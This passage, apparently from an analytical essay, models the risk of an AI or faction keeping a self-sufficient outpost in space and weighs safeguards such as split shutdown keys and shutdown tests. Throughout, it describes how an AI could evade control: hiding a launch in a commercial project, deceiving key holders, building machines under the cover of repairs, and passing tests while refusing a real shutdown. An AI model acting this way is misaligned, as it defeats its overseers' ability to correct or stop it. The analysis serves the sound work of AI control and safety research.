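| Chance that people regain Earth | Outpost survives 1% of the time | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
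| 5% | 0.05 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 30% | 0.3 | 3 | 15 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 6 | 30 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 9.5 | 47.5 |

Doubling either chance doubles the added risk. A reserve therefore adds the most risk when people are otherwise likely to win, and almost none when they are nearly certain to lose.

The 10% combines the chances of several steps. For example, the outpost might have a 50% chance of escaping destruction and then a 20% chance of becoming self-sufficient before its chips fail. If it survived but had only a one-in-five chance of ever threatening people again, the added risk would fall from 3 points to 0.6. If the AI had a 10% chance of seizing Earth, the 3 points would add only 0.3 points to the overall risk as seen from today.

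The two main inputs also affect each other. People strong enough to take Earth back from an AI would probably have capable AIs of their own and could search space thoroughly, so the outpost's chance of survival might be below 10%. But the war could destroy their launch sites and telescopes, which would give the outpost years to grow.

Trying to build an outpost could even hurt the AI's chances. If somebody noticed the launch and became suspicious early enough to raise the chance of regaining Earth from 30% to 35%, the risk of permanent loss would be

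1 − 0.35 × (1 − 0.10) = 68.5%

This is lower than the 70% chance of losing that people would face if the AI had never tried. With a 10% chance that the outpost survives, the attempt backfires if it raises people's chance of winning by more than about 3.3 percentage points. An AI that could put its outpost on somebody else's rocket, as part of an ordinary commercial project, would avoid most of that increase.

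By this arithmetic, an outpost in space moves the point of no return earlier in some cases. People might otherwise have until the end of the struggle on Earth to regain control, but with an outpost they might also have to act in space years before winning that struggle. But launching a reserve that adds 3 points would not itself be the point of no return in Kokotajlo's sense, because people could still reduce the risk a great deal.

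### The same test for a narrow faction

For a narrow faction, the 30% would be the chance that other people overthrow it. Chin and colleagues stress that control is always relative to somebody, and here the faction's members would still have control after everyone else had lost it.

Members of a faction also have lives, families and property on Earth, so if the faction lost, the winners could offer them an amnesty in return for the outpost's command codes. If this worked half the time, the added risk would fall from 3 points to 1.5. But a faction could prepare much more openly than a rogue AI. If that raised the outpost's chance of surviving to 30%, the added risk would be 4.5 points even with the amnesty offer.

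A deal with the faction would be hard to verify, because its leaders could surrender one outpost and hide another. If the AI had orders to reject commands given under duress, the winners would still face something very like a rogue AI after capturing the faction.

Before launch, rival governments might deter a faction by threatening to arrest its members, seize their companies or sabotage the seed. Such threats work better against people who expect to keep living on Earth than against an AI with copies elsewhere. However, a faction may have less to fear from its own population. Kokotajlo told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that "whoever controls all the AIs does not need humans", so strikes and mutinies might have little effect.

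*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) compares the belief that the first actor with a superintelligence will dominate everyone else with the belief that humanity will lose control of it. They differ mainly on whether the owners can keep the AI obedient. The paper adds that a country that won the race to superintelligence might not remain stable. A faction could split, or its members could grow old and disagree about who should succeed them, which would give others a chance to regain some control. An obedient AI might prevent this by enforcing the founders' wishes after their deaths, and a refuge in space would make that AI very hard to remove.

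### Keeping an outpost reversible

Four measures could help keep an outpost reversible, but people would have to build them in before launch. Stix and colleagues recommend giving an AI only the equipment and permissions it needs for its task, a general principle that applies to all four. They also warn that a very capable AI might persuade badly informed users to grant it more.

One measure is to keep the outpost dependent on imported parts, especially chips, and deliver them in small batches. If 9% of an outpost's 1,000 cards failed each year, it would need only about 90 replacements annually. A commenter on Forethought's study points out that governments already have some of the necessary powers, because they license launches and radio frequencies. Few rockets could carry a large seed. Forethought expects China's heavy Long March 9 to fly no earlier than 2030 and thinks Starship's other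 competitors are several years behind.

However, the outpost would fail slowly. If deliveries stopped and 9% of the remaining cards failed each year, a 1,000-card outpost would take about 44 years to fall below 16 cards, roughly the number needed to run a model with a trillion weights. Wear-out would probably shorten this a lot, but the AI could also hide a stockpile or learn to make simpler chips. Rules that kept outposts dependent on deliveries would also hurt honest companies, which want to make things in space so that they can launch less. A Moon base with a crew would be in danger if a war or a grounded rocket interrupted its supplies. Companies would have a reason to resist such rules, since light regulation is part of what attracts them to orbital computing.

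Operators could also divide the command keys among several parties. At present an operator alone can switch off its satellites. Cryptographers can split a key so that, for example, any three of five holders can use it together but two cannot. The table assumes that each holder has a 10% chance of being unreachable in an emergency and each share has a 5% chance of being stolen.

| Holders needed to order a shutdown | Chance that enough are reachable | Chance that thieves get enough shares |
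|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of 5 | 99.999% | 23% |
| Any 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 0.12% |
| All 5 | 59% | 0.00003% |

Requiring three of five parties to approve a shutdown looks like a good compromise, but governments would be reluctant to give a foreign rival any say over satellites that their armies use. A wrongful shutdown could also kill people at a crewed base.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* that even a superintelligence would have to obey the limits of computation and physics, which is a reason to trust good encryption. The main technical weakness is that an AI could get around the encryption by deceiving the people who hold the keys or having its robots disconnect the receiver. *ai takeover using space assets* describes space systems as increasingly vulnerable to cyberattack and slow to improve, partly because the hardware is so far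 away. Engineers could make the computers shut down unless they regularly received new permission. This would stop an AI that only blocked messages, but not one that could rebuild its own computers. Jamming or a broken antenna could also shut down an outpost whose AI had not gone rogue.

Limits on replication, such as Ellery's copy counter or a requirement that humans approve each new factory, would slow an outpost's growth. But a workshop that can make any spare part can also make a complete machine, one part at a time, so a capable AI could exceed the limits while appearing to do repairs. The limits would also seriously hurt legitimate industry, because the main attraction of self-replicating machines is rapid growth from a small shipment.

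Regular shutdown tests would show whether the other measures worked. Chin and colleagues describe control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and a good test would cover all three. The holders would agree to send the order, the outpost would turn off its computers, and people would check its power use and heat to confirm that it had. Tests would interrupt some of the service customers receive, and repeated heating and cooling could wear out the equipment.

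If an outpost passed 20 shutdown tests in a row, people could be 95% confident that shutdowns fail less than 14% of the time, but only if a real emergency is like a test. An AI that wanted to survive could obey every test and refuse the one order it expected to be permanent. Testers could make this harder by giving no warning and never saying whether they planned to restart the computers. They could also fit a simple power switch that the AI's software cannot operate. The switch would have to be out of reach of the AI's robots, but an outpost that repairs itself needs robots that can reach almost everything.
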